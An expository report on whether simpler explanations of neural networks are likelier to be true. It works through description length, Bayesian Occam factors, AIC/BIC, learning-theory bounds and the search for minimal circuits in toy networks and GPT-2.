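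The threshold is worth adding only if it saves more bits than are needed to specify it. If adding it to explanation A reduced the errors from 4 to 3, the bits needed to say which inputs were wrong would fall from 27.4 to 21.4. This saving of 6.0 bits would be less than the bits needed to specify the threshold. If the threshold removed two errors, it would save 12.4 bits, which would be enough to justify adding it.

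A two-part code that writes the threshold to a precision of 0.1 gives the same result, since a range of 10 contains 100 such values. In comments collected in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay treats bits and description lengths as a language complementary to that of log-likelihoods and Occam factors. The evidence also depends on the choice of prior. If the threshold could have been anywhere in a range of 1,000, the penalty for the same measurement would be 13.3 bits.

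Bayesian evidence suits neural networks better than a parameter count in one respect: it does not penalise an explanation for parameters that the data do not constrain, however many there are. The range of values for such a parameter is as wide after seeing the data as before, so its Occam factor is 1.

### AIC and BIC

The integral is often hard to calculate, and many researchers use one of two shortcuts. For a model with *k* free parameters, *n* data points and a best-fit probability *P̂*, the Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion are

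AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *P̂*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *P̂*

and the lower score wins. After conversion to bits, AIC adds 1.44 bits per parameter and BIC adds ½ log₂ *n*. With 256 data points, BIC's penalty is 4 bits per parameter.

The ½ log₂ *n* comes from the Occam factor. In well-behaved models, the range of plausible values for a parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as much data halves the range and adds one bit to the penalty. Grünwald derives the same penalty from the two-part code. There, it is best to write parameters down in steps of about 1/√*n*, because finer steps take more bits than they save. BIC leaves out everything that does not grow with *n*, including the width of the original range, so it gives 4 bits for a threshold where the full calculation gave 6.6.

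AIC and BIC both depend on a count of parameters, so they miss differences in flexibility between models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald's tutorial gives an example from the psychology of perception. Stevens's model gives the perceived brightness of a light as *ax*ᵇ, where *x* is its physical intensity, and Fechner's model gives it as *a* ln(*x* + *b*). Each has two free parameters, so AIC and BIC penalise them equally and choose whichever fits better. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model, with some noise, and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens's model fitted better in 67% of the trials, although Fechner's had produced the data, because Stevens's curves can bend in more ways and so can follow the noise more closely.

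A later version of MDL, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, corrects for this by replacing the count with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable patterns a model can produce. If the two models fit equally well, it favors Fechner's. It also removes the arbitrary code for hypotheses, at least when comparing a limited number of parametric models that meet certain regularity conditions. Mechanistic explanations seldom meet these conditions, since a circuit diagram with an English phrase attached to each part is not a parametric model.

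Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that it is unclear how a neural network's parameter count relates to its effective complexity. They use a prequential code, which never transmits the parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a model. The sender encodes each label using the model's current prediction, and both then train their copies on that label before moving to the next. The total number of bits measures how quickly the model learns to predict. This works well for measuring learning, but it does not produce a statement of the hypothesis, which is what someone looking for an explanation wants.

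### What counts as the data

All of these measures apply to some data, and for a neural network it is not obvious what the data are. In the experiment on matched parentheses, the network was the hypothesis and the sequences were the data. When the aim is to explain a network, the explanation is the hypothesis and the network supplies the data. Gauderis and colleagues write this as

*L*(network) = *L*(explanation) + *L*(network | explanation),

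where the second term is the cost of correcting the explanation until it matches the network. But a network has outputs, activations, weights and responses to interventions, and a code for one of these will favour different explanations from a code for another.

The worked example encoded only outputs, so the best explanation is the shortest program that reproduces them, whatever the network does inside. A network that had memorised all 256 answers would have received exactly the same explanation as one that computed them by a neat rule. Gauderis and colleagues therefore say that such a code ensures only behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the explanation and the network give the same answers. The five-neuron network's outputs on the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Listing them takes four bits, and an account of its neurons is unlikely to be shorter.

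Activations describe the network's internals, including parts that don't affect its output. For example, the idle gender neuron in Sutter and colleagues' thought experiment takes different values for different sentences. A code for activations uses bits to record those values, and an explanation that mentions the neuron can reduce the number of bits needed.

Weights also contain another kind of irrelevant detail. In the five-neuron network, doubling the weights into *r* and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The new weights include 2 and ½ as well as 1 and −1, so they will usually take more bits to write down, although the network computes the same thing in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for splitting a network's weights into components. The goal is a short description of the computation that the network performs on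 an input, but the method looks for a short description of the weights that matter on that input, which the paper describes as only a proxy.

Responses to interventions are the data closest to what a mechanistic explanation claims. Suppose the data for the five-neuron network are its answers after every possible swap of a single neuron's activation. With 4 bases, 4 sources and 5 neurons, there are 80 answers. The one-sided account predicts the 32 that involve *r* or *s*, and the overlap account predicts the 32 that involve *p* or *q*. Each leaves 48 answers unexplained, which take 48 bits to list directly. A complete list of the network's weights predicts all 80. It has 19 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so it takes about 30 bits if the layout of the network and its final threshold are already agreed. This is shorter than either account combined with its unexplained answers, so there is no need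 to break the tie between the two accounts. A more efficient code for the 48 answers would narrow the gap, and in a large network a full list of weights would be far too long to serve as an explanation. If the data were only the network's outputs, a four-bit table would describe them in far fewer bits than the list of weights.

Gauderis and colleagues set a similar requirement in general terms. Their stricter standard is that a reader must be able to reconstruct what each explained component does, to within some tolerance. If this also holds on data from interventions, the explanation is causally faithful. They measure the length of an explanation as the bits needed to describe the components and their wiring, plus the bits needed to connect each component to ideas the reader already has. The first part depends only on the network and the chosen code, so a computer can minimise it, but the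 second depends on the reader. A new way of dividing up the network, such as replacing many plain components with a few strange ones, may shorten the first part but lengthen the second by more, making the whole explanation longer for that reader.

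## Theoretical arguments that simpler hypotheses are likelier to be true

Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have given several arguments for preferring simple hypotheses. Some start from probability, some from the number of short hypotheses, and others from the value of predicting well or of not changing one's mind too often. These arguments don't all use "simple" in the same sense, and some make no claim about truth. They also assume that investigators have limited data and can't take apart the world they are studying. Someone explaining a neural network can run it as often as they like and alter any part of it, which changes the strength of each argument.

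### Sharp predictions and vague ones

Suppose a friend who likes pranks tosses a coin to decide who does a chore, and wins on heads. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, compare the hypothesis that the coin is fair with the hypothesis that it has two heads. They call the second hypothesis simpler because it allows only one result. Each head doubles the odds in its favour, so after five heads a person who began with even odds should think a two-headed coin 32 times as likely as a fair one. Five heads are less probable with a fair coin because the fair-coin hypothesis spreads its probability equally over 32 possible sequences.

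MacKay applies the same reasoning to the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people continue it with 15 and 19, adding 4 each time. The rule "replace *x* with −*x*³/11 + 9*x*²/11 + 23/11" also fits all four numbers, but it continues with −19.9 and 1,043.8. MacKay compares two families of rules, those that add a whole number and cubic rules with fractions as coefficients. If the starting number and the added number could each have been any whole number from −50 to 50, the adding family gives the sequence a probability of 1/101², or about 1 in 10,000. The cubic family has three fractions to set as well as the starting number, and it gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. If both families have equal prior probabilities, the odds in favour of adding are about forty million to one.

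This calculation depends on the assumed ranges, but it doesn't assume that simple rules are more common than complicated ones. In a reply collected in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, MacKay called anyone who biases a model towards simplicity for some arbitrary reason "deluded and dangerous".

A hypothesis that is simple in this sense can be hard to write down. Astronomers in the 1920s knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more each century than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. One measurement put the excess at 41.6 arc-seconds, with a standard deviation of about 2. Einstein's general relativity predicts 42.9 and has no adjustable parameters. Newton's theory could also fit the measurement with a fudge factor, such as an undiscovered planet, but that factor could have been adjusted to fit almost any other number. Jefferys and Berger assume that the fudged theory's predictions spread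 around zero with a standard deviation of 50, and get odds of 28.6 to 1 in favor of general relativity. The odds are still at least 15 to 1 for any distribution that is symmetric about zero and decreases away from it. General relativity is surely not the shorter theory to state, and the odds favor it only because its prediction was so narrow.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simplicity could also be built into the prior probabilities, by giving higher priors to equations with fewer parameters. Jefferys and Berger object that this seems to beg the question. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on parsimony. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the curve is a parabola,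 possibly a straight one". Bayesians usually reply by comparing the line only with curves whose squared term is not zero. The rules of probability then allow the line to have the higher prior, but they don't require it.

The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes a "razor of silence", which prefers A to "A and B", from a "razor of denial", which prefers "A and not B" to "A and B". Suppose ten attention heads in a network can do a task on their own. "These ten heads are enough" is a safer claim than "these ten heads are enough, and so are those twelve", because the second adds a claim that could be false. "These ten heads are enough, and nothing else contributes" also adds a claim, so logic alone gives it no advantage over the version with the other twelve. A researcher who presents the smallest circuit as *the* mechanism is usually claiming that nothing else contributes.

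How far the Bayesian argument applies to an explanation of a network depends on whether the explanation still has adjustable parameters. Finished mechanistic explanations often have none. For example, the two accounts of the five-neuron network predict its outputs and the results of swaps equally well, so the evidence favours neither.

The Occam factor matters more while a researcher is fitting an explanation. Suppose a layer has 1,024 neurons. One researcher predicts before any test that neuron 300 carries out a certain step, and another predicts only that some neuron does. If the test singles out neuron 300, that result was 1,024 times as probable under the specific hypothesis, an advantage of 10 bits. The rotations allowed in swapping tests give researchers far more room to adjust an explanation. Activations in the smallest GPT-2 are lists of 768 numbers, and a rotation of such a list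 has 294,528 free parameters. Unless a wide range of rotations would have worked equally well, an explanation that relies on a particular rotation should receive a large penalty. The usual score for swapping tests doesn't include this penalty.

### Few hypotheses are short

Another argument is that there are few short hypotheses, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the data by luck. *Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987) turned this idea into a theorem about learning.

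The core of the proof is a count. Suppose a researcher tests explanations on *m* inputs drawn at random and keeps any that predict the network's output every time. Call an explanation bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of all inputs. A given bad explanation passes all the tests with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. At most 2ᵇ explanations have *b* bits or fewer. The chance that any bad explanation of that length survives is therefore at most

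2ᵇ(1 − *ε*)ᵐ.

To keep this chance below *δ*, it is enough to run

*m* ≥ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

tests. The table uses an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fooled.

| Longest explanation allowed | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 2,100 |
| 70 bits | about 5,500 |
| 1,000 bits | about 70,000 |
| 7,000 bits | about 486,000 |

The last row roughly matches the search for circuits in GPT-2. It takes about 7,000 bits to specify which of the model's roughly 30,000 connections belong to Chen and colleagues' smaller circuit. If a researcher searches all circuits of that size using a few thousand sentences, the bound does not guarantee that the selected circuit is right on 99% of sentences. The circuit may still be that accurate, because the bound is for the worst case.

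*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives another example of searching many hypotheses with few tests. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis compared so many points in the scan that some of them appeared to respond. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Using 300 sentences, it correlates many directions in the model's activations with whether a film review is positive, and several correlations pass the usual significance test. A correction for the number of comparisons should remove them. The paper warns that when tests can't single out one explanation, larger and more complex sets of candidates make a spurious fit more likely.

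Blumer and colleagues require only that a learner find a hypothesis that fits the examples and whose length grows more slowly than the number of examples. The hypothesis doesn't have to be the shortest one, which can be computationally intractable to find.

The theorem's bound depends on the number of explanations, 2ᵇ, rather than their length. It would be the same for any 2ᵇ explanations listed in advance, however long they were, so the theorem does not prove Occam's razor. Cosma Shalizi objects to reading it as a proof in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Judea Pearl had already written in 1978, in the analysis that Blumer and colleagues built on, that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

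In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann described an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses and needs no more data than one that considers only the simplest. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there is often no most complex hypothesis, because the same hypothesis can always be written at greater length. A more serious problem is that an arbitrary list of hypotheses may leave out the truth and everything close to it, and a learner who doesn't yet know the truth can't check. If the list is ordered by length, the learner can raise the length limit until a hypothesis fits the data.

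Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to believe simple hypotheses. They regard length as a convenient way to organise a search, and say that other measures with a lowest value could in principle be used instead.

People who explain networks have an easier way to guard against explanations that fit by luck. They can choose an explanation by any method and then test it on inputs that played no part in the choice. Because they are then testing only one explanation, the factor 2ᵇ disappears and about 690 tests are enough, whether the explanation takes 20 bits or a million. New data are expensive in many sciences, but for a network they usually take only a little computer time to generate.

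In 1999 Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first is that if two models do equally well on new data, we should prefer the simpler one because simplicity is good in itself. The second is that if two models do equally well on the data used to fit them, the simpler one will probably do better on new data. Domingos accepted the first and argued that the second is not true in general. We seldom need to rely on the second when explaining a network, because we can collect new data from the network and test the explanations on it.

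### Better predictions from a false model

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to argue for a more modest role for simplicity. When we fit a model with *k* free parameters to noisy data, its fit overstates how well it will predict new data from the same source. Under Akaike's conditions, the overstatement in log-likelihood averages about *k*, so subtracting *k* from the log-likelihood gives a less biased estimate of predictive accuracy. Multiplying this estimate by −2 gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC).

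The model that predicts best on average may still be false. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 on average to a network's score for some answer, and the effect varies from input to input with a standard deviation of 1. Ann assumes that the neuron's average effect is zero. Ben estimates it from 25 inputs. On new inputs, Ann's mistake adds 0.1² = 0.01 to her average squared error, while the uncertainty in Ben's estimate adds 1/25 = 0.04 to his. Ann therefore predicts better on average, even though her assumption is false.

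If Ben used 100 inputs, he would do as well as Ann. With 10,000, his extra error would be 0.0001, a hundredth of hers. The simpler model had an advantage only because data was scarce, and someone who has the network on their own computer can easily run 10,000 inputs. Akaike's correction also can't break the tie in the five-neuron network, because neither account has a parameter to estimate.

### Fewer changes of mind

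Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010) observe in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* that philosophers who defend Occam's razor often point to better predictions or greater convenience. Kevin Kelly's own defence is that, in the worst case, an investigator who follows the razor retracts fewer opinions on the way to the truth than one who doesn't.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many components a behaviour depends on, and some have effects so small that only long testing reveals them. Tests can show that a component matters, but they can never fully rule out others. A researcher who always reports the number found so far changes their answer once for each new component. Now suppose the researcher has found two components but switches their answer from two to three on a hunch. If no third turns up, they must eventually go back to two, or they would never reach the truth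 if there were only two. A third component may then appear, and they have to say three again. They have now changed their answer three times, when reporting only the number found would have required one change.

Kelly's argument is a good reason to start with small circuits and add components when tests require them, but it doesn't show that two is probably the right number. It also assumes that some test will eventually expose a mistaken answer. No swap of a single neuron will ever force someone who believes either account of the five-neuron network to retract it, so the argument gives them no reason to switch.

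### Which language, and which world

A puzzle that Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s applies to all the arguments that measure simplicity by length. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until 2050 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2050 and green afterwards. Every emerald observed so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but an English speaker finds the first hypothesis simpler. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would find the second simpler, because they would have to define green as "grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards".

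Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that simplicity depends on language, and argue that what a learner can feasibly learn also depends on language. Some logical rules consist of a fixed number of "and" clauses joined by "or". Learning such a rule from examples can be intractable if the learner must express it in the same form, but feasible if the learner may use "or" clauses joined by "and". This is a good reason for a learner to care about language, but we can't infer from it which language would give short descriptions of a trained network's mechanisms.

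Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs instead of choosing a single hypothesis. Each program of length *ℓ* starts with a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), which is updated as data arrive. If a computable process generates the data, the averaged predictions converge on the right ones. This can look like a proof that favouring short programs leads to the truth.

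Keinath-Esmail and Louis report two objections to the theory. Tom Sterkenburg argues that it contains a hidden inductive assumption, that the right predictions are ones a computer could produce. If so, the supposed justification of Occam's razor is circular. Sven Neth points out that defenders answer the worry about the choice of language by appealing to the ideal version of the theory, which no computer can run. Actual predictions require an approximation, and then the choice of language matters again.

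The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning imply that we can't expect an explanation to predict untested cases better than chance without assuming that some functions are likelier than others. Suppose a network has 256 possible inputs and yes/no outputs, and a researcher has tested 200 of the inputs. If every function from inputs to outputs were equally likely, even a short explanation that fit all 200 results would predict the other 56 no better than a random guess. There are 2²⁵⁶ such functions, and at most 2²⁰ of them have a 20-bit description. To expect the short explanation to keep working, we must assume that functions with short descriptions turn up vastly more often than they would if all functions were equally likely. That may well be true of trained networks, but it is a claim about training that logic alone can't establish.

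Sober's general view is similar: simplicity counts as evidence only where background facts make it so. An example from Jefferys and Berger illustrates this, although they use it to support the Bayesian razor. The compiler of a table of sines has about 100 entries that end in 5 and rounds each up or down at random. If a rival table has the same pattern of rounding, copying is a far better explanation than coincidence, which had a chance of about one in 2¹⁰⁰. Copying is also simpler because it assumes one source instead of two, but the inference works only because the compiler rounded at random. If both compilers had always rounded up, the match would not be evidence of copying. For the same reason, identical mistakes in two students' exams are grounds for suspicion in a way that two perfect scores are not.

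Whether a simpler explanation of a network is likelier to be true also depends on background facts. Suppose a language model gives the same strange wrong answer to a question in French and in English. A single shared mechanism would be the simpler explanation, but if the training text contained that error in both languages, two separate mechanisms would also have led to the same answer in both.

### What the tests leave open

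Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as unusual objects of science because researchers can observe them exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene on any part at any time. Scientists in other fields worry about overfitting because their data are scarce and noisy. With neural networks, that worry is reasonable when there are a huge number of candidate explanations or too few tests, and the remedy in both cases is to run more tests.

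*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that, when at least one candidate answers every query correctly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it. The set may still contain several explanations when the researcher runs out of tests or of ideas for new ones. In Bayesian terms, these explanations give equal probability to the data, so the odds between them are the same as before testing.

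Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as "reliable indicators of truth" and rank simplicity among the most important, along with success on new data and being hard to vary. They think that, all else equal, the simpler explanation is more likely to be true, and they refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence of this claim. They say the right measure of simplicity for networks is an open question.

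One of their examples is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred system, both of which could fit the data. MacKay discusses the same choice and notes that in the Earth-centred model, two adjustable numbers for every planet happen to equal the period and radius of the sun's supposed path around the Earth. If the planets circle the sun, this match is expected. The example therefore resembles Mercury's orbit, where one theory predicted what the other accommodated. It only weakly supports choosing the simpler theory when the evidence is exactly equal.

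*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts the appeal to explanatory virtues such as simplicity, but treats them as either prior probabilities or limits on which explanations a researcher will consider. Readers should regard such a limit as an assumption, not a finding. The paper adds that these virtues may not single out one explanation, because many incompatible circuits can be both faithful and minimal. In one small example, two minimal circuits are mirror images, so no preference that treats mirror images equally could choose between them.

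I think this is right, and it doesn't rule out Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim. A prior can be a reliable indicator of truth if it matches how often things occur. For a trained network, the relevant frequency is how often training produces one mechanism rather than another. Suppose someone trained 1,000 small networks on exclusive-or from different random starting weights, and a more detailed test showed that 800 used the one-sided method and 200 the overlap method. For the next network trained in the same way, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the one-sided account, whichever formula was shorter. If the shorter mechanism were the more common one across many tasks, its length would be evidence about a new network, at least for that code and that way of training.

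I think the smallest circuit is probably the wrong explanation for networks trained with certain methods. Dropout, a common one, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. A network with spare copies of a mechanism loses less accuracy when this happens, so training may favour spare copies. An explanation of such a network that includes the copies would be longer, but it could easily be more probable.

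## Exhaustive searches of small networks: does the smallest circuit win?

In a small enough network, a researcher can list every possible circuit, test each one and count those that pass. If one passing circuit were usually smaller than all the others, preferring the smallest would at least select a single explanation, though not necessarily the correct one. How often there is a single smallest circuit depends on how the researcher defines "smallest", what counts as a part, and what values the researcher gives to the parts left out.

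### Minimal circuits and smallest circuits

Circuit researchers usually call a circuit minimal if removing any part makes it fail at its task, but the network may contain a smaller one that also works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a toy network with two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Node 1 copies *x*₂, nodes 2 and 3 both copy *x*₁, nodes 4 and 5 both compute the exclusive-or of the inputs, and node 6 is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals *x*₂.

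| Grade | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

Removing just one of nodes 2 and 3 breaks the locally minimal example, but removing both does not. Of the 64 possible subsets of nodes, 16 reproduce the output perfectly. Five of these are subset-minimal, and the smallest of the five is node 1 alone, so choosing by size gives a unique answer for this network.

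However, the winning circuit, which contains only node 1, describes the intact network poorly. Flipping any one of the six nodes changes whether the number of 1s is odd, and so flips the output.

Published tests of minimality have mostly been of the weaker kinds. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the attention heads that GPT-2 uses for the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others are missing, so removing one head can look harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore accepted a head as part of a minimal circuit if removing it made a difference when some group of the circuit's other heads was also removed. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023. Their program deletes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller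 circuit. In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues added statistical tests, including one of whether each connection in a circuit matters more than a connection added at random.

### All 32 circuits in the five-neuron network

The five-neuron network from the start of the report is small enough to search by hand. Its first layer has *r* ("A and not B"), *s* ("B and not A") and *t* ("A and B"). In the second layer, *p* is *r* + *s* + *t* and *q* is *t* − *r* − *s*. The network outputs 1 if *p* − *q* is above one half. The table shows how many of the 32 subsets of neurons give the right answer on all four inputs, under three ways of treating the neurons outside the subset.

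| Value given to each neuron left out | Perfect circuits | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | *r*, *s*, *p* |
| Its average over the four inputs | 4 | *r*, *s*, *p* and *r*, *s*, *q* (a tie) |
| Any value it takes on some input, chosen separately for each neuron | 2 | *r*, *s*, *p*, *q* |

So the same network has one smallest circuit, two smallest circuits, or a different and larger one, depending on the kind of ablation. The circuit *r*, *s*, *q* barely passes. With *t* fixed at its average of 1/4, *q* is slightly active when A and B are equal and inactive when they differ. On equal inputs, *p* − *q* is exactly one half, which counts as a 0.

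All of these smallest circuits leave out *t*. The overlap account requires neuron *p* to compute "A or B", but *p* no longer does so without *t*. Anyone who prefers the smallest circuit will therefore reject the overlap account every time, even though that account scores perfectly on the swapping test.

The network also shows why deleting neurons one at a time can go wrong. With left-out neurons set to zero, *r*, *s* and *p* make a perfect circuit, but adding *t* breaks it, because on the input (1, 1) *t* switches *p* on and there is no *q* to cancel it. Suppose a program starts with all five neurons and tries to delete them in the order *q*, *p*, *t*, *s*, *r*. It can't delete *q* while *t* is still there. It then keeps *p*, deletes *t*, and keeps *s* and *r*. The result has four neurons, but *q* is now never active, and a second pass would remove it. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating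 the passes until nothing more can be deleted always gives a locally minimal circuit, though not always a subset-minimal one.

### Counting explanations in trained networks

Méloux and colleagues ran much larger searches on trained networks, using two strategies. The first is to find circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour and then try to work out what their neurons compute. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry out its steps.

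In one network trained on exclusive-or, the circuit-first strategy yielded 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total, because more than one assignment of logical steps to neurons can fit the same activations. The algorithm-first strategy yielded 159 perfect minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms.

The count of 85 circuits may overstate the problem for someone who prefers small ones, because a perfect circuit that gains an idle connection stays perfect and is counted again, as *r*, *s*, *p* and *r*, *s*, *p*, *q* both were above. Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits above a sparsity cut-off, so their total leaves out large circuits but not the smallest. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had all met a minimality requirement. Keeping only the mappings with the fewest neurons might still shorten that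 list, since a minimal mapping isn't necessarily the smallest.

The counts rose steeply with the size of the network, with two of the medians that Méloux and colleagues report going from 38 to 910,000 and from 8 to 3,700. The counts fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, presumably because a neuron that serves two tasks can be interpreted in fewer ways. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits. A language model is much larger than these networks and also learns many more tasks. Those differences would have opposite effects on the count, so it is hard to guess from toy networks how many explanations a language model would have.

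### Could bits break the tie?

A defender of simplicity can reasonably reply to these large counts that minimality is a yes-or-no test, whereas a code gives every explanation a length and so shows how much simpler one is than another. Suppose one explanation is 10 bits shorter than each of 84 rivals. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the short one is 1,024 times as probable as any single rival and about 12 times as probable as all of them together.

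The reply gets weaker as the number of rival explanations grows. Against 910,000 rivals, an explanation 20 bits shorter than each of them is only about 1.15 times as probable as all of them combined. It is still the best single guess, but a researcher who reports it as *the* mechanism has almost an even chance of being wrong, even if the prior is accurate.

Two candidates can also have exactly the same length, like the mirror-image circuits in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They belong to a network with one yes/no input, *X*, and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy *X*. The output is "A or B", so it always equals *X*. There are four possible circuits, and any node outside the circuit is set to 0:

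- With neither node, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever *X* is 1.
- With only A, the output equals *X*.
- With only B, the output equals *X*.
- With both nodes, nothing has changed, so the output equals *X*.

Three circuits are perfect, and two of them, A alone and B alone, have the fewest nodes. Swapping the labels A and B turns one into the other without changing the network. Any criterion that ignores labels must therefore score them equally, whether it counts nodes or bits. A code could break the tie by listing A before B and giving A the shorter name, but then the choice would depend only on how the nodes were numbered.

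One more experiment rules out both of the smallest circuits. When A is set to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result correctly. The other two give the observed results a probability of zero, so no prior in favour of short explanations could make either of them probable.

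Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks, and slight differences between copies could make a code more misleading. If A's weights took 30 bits to write down and B's took 34, the code would favour A by 16 to 1, even though both nodes were active whenever *X* was 1 and an explanation containing only A would leave out half the mechanism.

### The unit and the ablation in GPT-2

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that anyone looking for a circuit has to choose the smallest unit it can contain. In the smallest GPT-2, a common choice gives 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons) with 32,491 connections between them. A random set of 1,000 connections, only 3% of the total, touches practically every component. So a circuit can contain a small fraction of the connections and still include every head.

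In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such decisions matter on the Mary-and-John task by varying seven choices, including the kind of ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, and the score a circuit has to reach. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The kind of ablation and the altered prompts, acting together, accounted for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. If a behaviour appears to need only a few dozen connections, that may therefore be due more to the ablation than to GPT-2.

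Mahale also used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers do most of the computation and how widely it is spread. The rule attributed most of the computation to the model's late layers in 74% of the circuits it classed as sparse, and to the early layers in 84% of those it classed as distributed. A preference for small circuits would therefore usually favour the late layers.

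But small circuits often led to different statements. In 2,492 of the analyses the circuit had just 10 connections, and two of these analyses picked at random disagreed 45% of the time. The circuits still contained some information, because when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two analyses disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, and just over half of the surviving analyses used a score that rejected almost nothing, so a stricter set of analyses might agree more often.

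### Finding the smallest circuit is hard

Searching every subset is feasible for five neurons, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that for networks made of plain layers of neurons, cleverer methods mostly cannot avoid the exhaustive search.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the network's answer on one particular input. In the worst case, every known method for solving this problem can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Keeping the network shallow does not help, and on standard assumptions about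 which problems are hard, no efficient method is guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Counting the circuits is also intractable, so researchers can't expect a fast general method for finding how many candidates tie.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. Suppose a researcher switches off neurons one after another in a fixed order. The intact network gives the right answer and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one neuron must break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit has one neuron that it certainly needs, but it may also contain hundreds of unnecessary ones.

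Adolfi and colleagues argue that Conmy and colleagues' program is unlikely to solve the hard problem, because it runs too fast. They think it gives interesting results in some cases partly because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. When a paper about a large model presents a small circuit, that circuit is normally the smallest that one method found, and a much smaller one may exist. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

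### Circuits with a proof of minimality

Hadad and colleagues get stronger guarantees by requiring a circuit to stay close to the full network's output on every slightly altered version of an input, whatever realistic values the left-out parts take. Under suitable conditions, adding a part to a working circuit then never breaks it, because the added part takes one particular value from the range the circuit already had to tolerate. With this property, a single pass of one-at-a-time deletion is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit. The last row of the table for the five-neuron network used a requirement of this kind.

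To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit must contain at least one. No working circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest collection of parts that includes at least one from each blocking set found so far. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

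Such a proof does not show that the circuit is unique. In the "A or B" network, A and B together form a blocking set, and a circuit can satisfy it by including either one.

The experiments also show that a search for small circuits can return ones that fail when the input changes slightly. On handwritten digits, testing on sampled inputs gave circuits that averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed faithful on all slightly altered images. Circuits proven to stay faithful on all of these images averaged 15.8 neurons, and each took about ten minutes of computing instead of a third of a second.

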